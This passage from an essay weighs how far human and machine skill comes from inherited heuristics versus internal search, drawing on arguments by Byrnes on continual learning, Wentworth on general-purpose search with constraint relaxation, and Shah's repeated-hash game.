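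The reliability of an inherited technique therefore depends on the feedback that shaped it, and the person who inherits it often doesn't know how good that feedback was. A language model learns from writing about engineering and writing about bloodletting in the same way, by predicting the next token. The text may show which practices people later abandoned, but if nobody ever found out that a practice was useless, the model has little evidence that it was. The chess networks had much more reliable training data because every label came from a strong program playing a game with exact rules.

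Internal search does not remove this dependence on feedback. Another participant in the discussion of the 2019 paper noted that search handles new situations well only if the system can identify its options, predict their results, and judge how good those results would be. A healer can search by imagining bleeding one patient and resting another, but he will choose wrongly if bad feedback has taught him that bleeding works.

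Slow feedback also limits the value of faster thinking. A commenter on Pope's post imagined an AI that designs an experiment in an hour and succeeds 75% of the time, compared with a person who needs a week and succeeds half the time. If each experiment takes three weeks to run, the AI achieves only about twice as many successes per day. In such a field, a system might search far more than people do and still wait almost as long to learn which of its ideas were right.

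### Learning from results or from steps

Two learners can inherit very different things from the same expert. The chess networks were trained only on the results of a search, whereas participants in the sorting experiment saw each comparison. An apprentice bow maker usually sees the steps of carving, but not the options his teacher silently rejected.

The chess networks show that a learner can develop some look-ahead from results alone. Recorded steps give it more information but don't guarantee that it will search. If a mathematician's notes record three approaches and explain why two failed, a model trained on them might learn to propose and test approaches in writing, or it might learn only that the third approach usually works on this kind of problem.

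Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, argued that copying leaves out something more basic, the ability to keep learning, even when the learner sees every step. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagined training a transformer to predict another program's moves as that program learns the video game Breakout over a million rounds. Developers then freeze the transformer's parameters and let it play.

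Byrnes does not expect this copy to keep improving as the original would. The original improved by changing its parameters according to a particular rule. The copy's parameters are fixed, so it would have to reproduce millions of those changes in its activations alone. He grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, and that real models can imitate a few steps of learning. For longer periods, he thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning process would produce is to run it.

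Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model may imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least well enough to imitate someone spending years building a field absent from the training data.

Byrnes points out that people invented language, mathematics and science with no one to copy. He imagines sealing a community of geniuses in a virtual world for the equivalent of 100 years, and says they would emerge with new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He does not think that language models with fixed parameters could do this, even if their working memory could hold much longer texts.

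His complaint that researchers define the problem too narrowly has some support. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, also observe that the field largely treats continual learning as managing context, the text available to a model while it works.

One commenter objected that a model with a database could keep recording its discoveries and using them later, and that the database could in principle come to hold as much useful knowledge as 1,000 unwritten textbooks. Byrnes replied that by continual learning he meant gaining new ways of thinking about the world, not just new records. That distinction is real, but textbooks also convey ways of thinking, and people need books to build on the work of earlier generations. The disagreement is about how much a mind with fixed parameters can gain from a new textbook.

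Another commenter mentioned a method from the company Sakana AI, in which one network turns a document directly into changes to a language model's parameters. Byrnes doubted that this met his definition either, but his argument does not rule out a system that learns by changing its parameters. He explicitly left open whether language models could one day learn this way, but said the learning would then come from the code that made the changes rather than from imitation.

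Later events count against the more pessimistic readings of Byrnes's argument. By Alpöge's account, Claude contributed decisive ideas to their proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But Alpöge guided the work, which lasted six weeks and built on theories mathematicians had already developed. That is very different from building a science over 100 years, and nobody has run anything like Byrnes's sealed experiment.

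Byrnes's examples make a good case that copying can't fully explain human knowledge, but they don't establish how much of the rest came from internal search. People had no outside teacher, but they could test their ideas on the world and copy one another. AlphaZero, another of his examples of real learning, improved with the help of a tree search that ran in a program outside the network. A learner can use internal search, outer search or both to go far beyond what anyone has shown it.

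### What a new problem requires

People can't copy a solution to a problem nobody has solved. In Wentworth's account, they handle such problems mainly by general-purpose search, his broad term for a process that takes almost any goal and returns a plan. His example is a colleague who, over a couple of years, built a prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. The colleague did most of his tasks only once, so he can't have learned a separate routine for each.

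Wentworth thinks people manage this mainly by working with constraints instead of complete plans. Someone planning a grocery trip may have little free time but many stores to choose from, so she first looks for a gap in her calendar and ignores everything else. She then picks a store near where she will be. If she remembers that frozen food has to go straight home, she looks for a gap at the end of the day.

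Suppose she has 40 possible gaps, 12 stores and five routes. There are 2,400 complete plans, but if she can settle one choice at a time, she needs to consider at most 57 options. Temporarily ignoring some constraints in this way is called problem relaxation. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives a straight line to the exit, and its length helps decide which passages to explore first.

Wentworth observes that such guides depend more on the environment than on the goal. Looking first for a free gap in the calendar also helps a busy person plan a holiday or a visit to the cinema. This helps explain how someone could handle many new goals with a modest number of heuristics. Wentworth also leaves some room for search in the narrow sense, allowing that people may run through candidates once they have reduced a large problem to a small one.

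Wentworth adds that search often breaks a problem into smaller ones of the same kind. A program planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle might first look for a route to Sacramento. A procedure that accepts any destination can be reused for each part, so it is useful even to a system with a single final goal. He expects training to favour such a procedure because the network can store it once and apply it many times.

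Vendrov was impressed by the argument from general ways of producing heuristics, but he thought the advantage of reuse applied only to recurrent networks. *Searching for Search* explains that information in a transformer moves through the layers in one direction, so a step that the search needs five times would have to be learned separately in five places. The Sokoban network is consistent with this, because it runs the same layers repeatedly. A language model can also partly get around the limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it again.

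Wentworth's account also includes inherited technique, since he describes stored solutions to common subproblems as a way to speed up search. His colleague presumably did not have to work out how to send a parcel. Many of the tasks were new to the colleague but not to the people around him, so the example does not show how much he invented.

A commenter, Oliver Sourbut, described a case that involves almost no search. Someone recognizes a standard type of statistical problem, recalls the usual method, judges that it will work, and applies it. If her knowledge is good enough, she considers only that method. If it had seemed too slow for the amount of data, she would have looked for another. Whether she searches therefore depends on how well her inherited knowledge fits the problem, and an observer who sees only the easy cases could conclude that she never searches.

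Rohin Shah went further and argued that heuristics are enough for any level of performance on realistic tasks. He reasoned partly that people usually lack a model accurate enough to simulate the results of their actions, so they "need something else". He restricted the claim to realistic tasks because of the repeated-hash game, in which a function scrambles the string after each letter the player adds.

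How much inheritance would help in this game depends on how the game starts. If a single player always started with an empty string, somebody could find a winning sequence once and teach it to everyone else. The commenter who proposed the game therefore gave the player an opponent or, in the one-player version, a random starting string. If that string were 256 bits long, there would be about 10⁷⁷ possible starts, far too many to store an answer for each. Because of the scrambling, solving one start also doesn't help with another. The game thus almost exactly satisfies the toy model's assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy.

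Shah later became less sure that a network could not learn the version with a random start. With unlimited capacity, a network could memorize every answer, and he would not have been surprised if a real one did somewhat better than chance. The general claim would still fail, because a player who can compute the scrambling function can do much better than that just by trying a few sequences.

Cryptographers designed such functions to have no exploitable regularities, whereas wood, rivers and diseases have many, which is why techniques for dealing with them are worth handing down. The game therefore proves that some tasks require search, but it gives little evidence of how common those tasks are outside cryptography. Search also succeeds in the game only because the player can predict the result of each sequence exactly, which a bow maker or a physician rarely can. Even in this game, a player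 could inherit the technique of trying one sequence after another until the result begins with a 1, which always works if a winning sequence exists.
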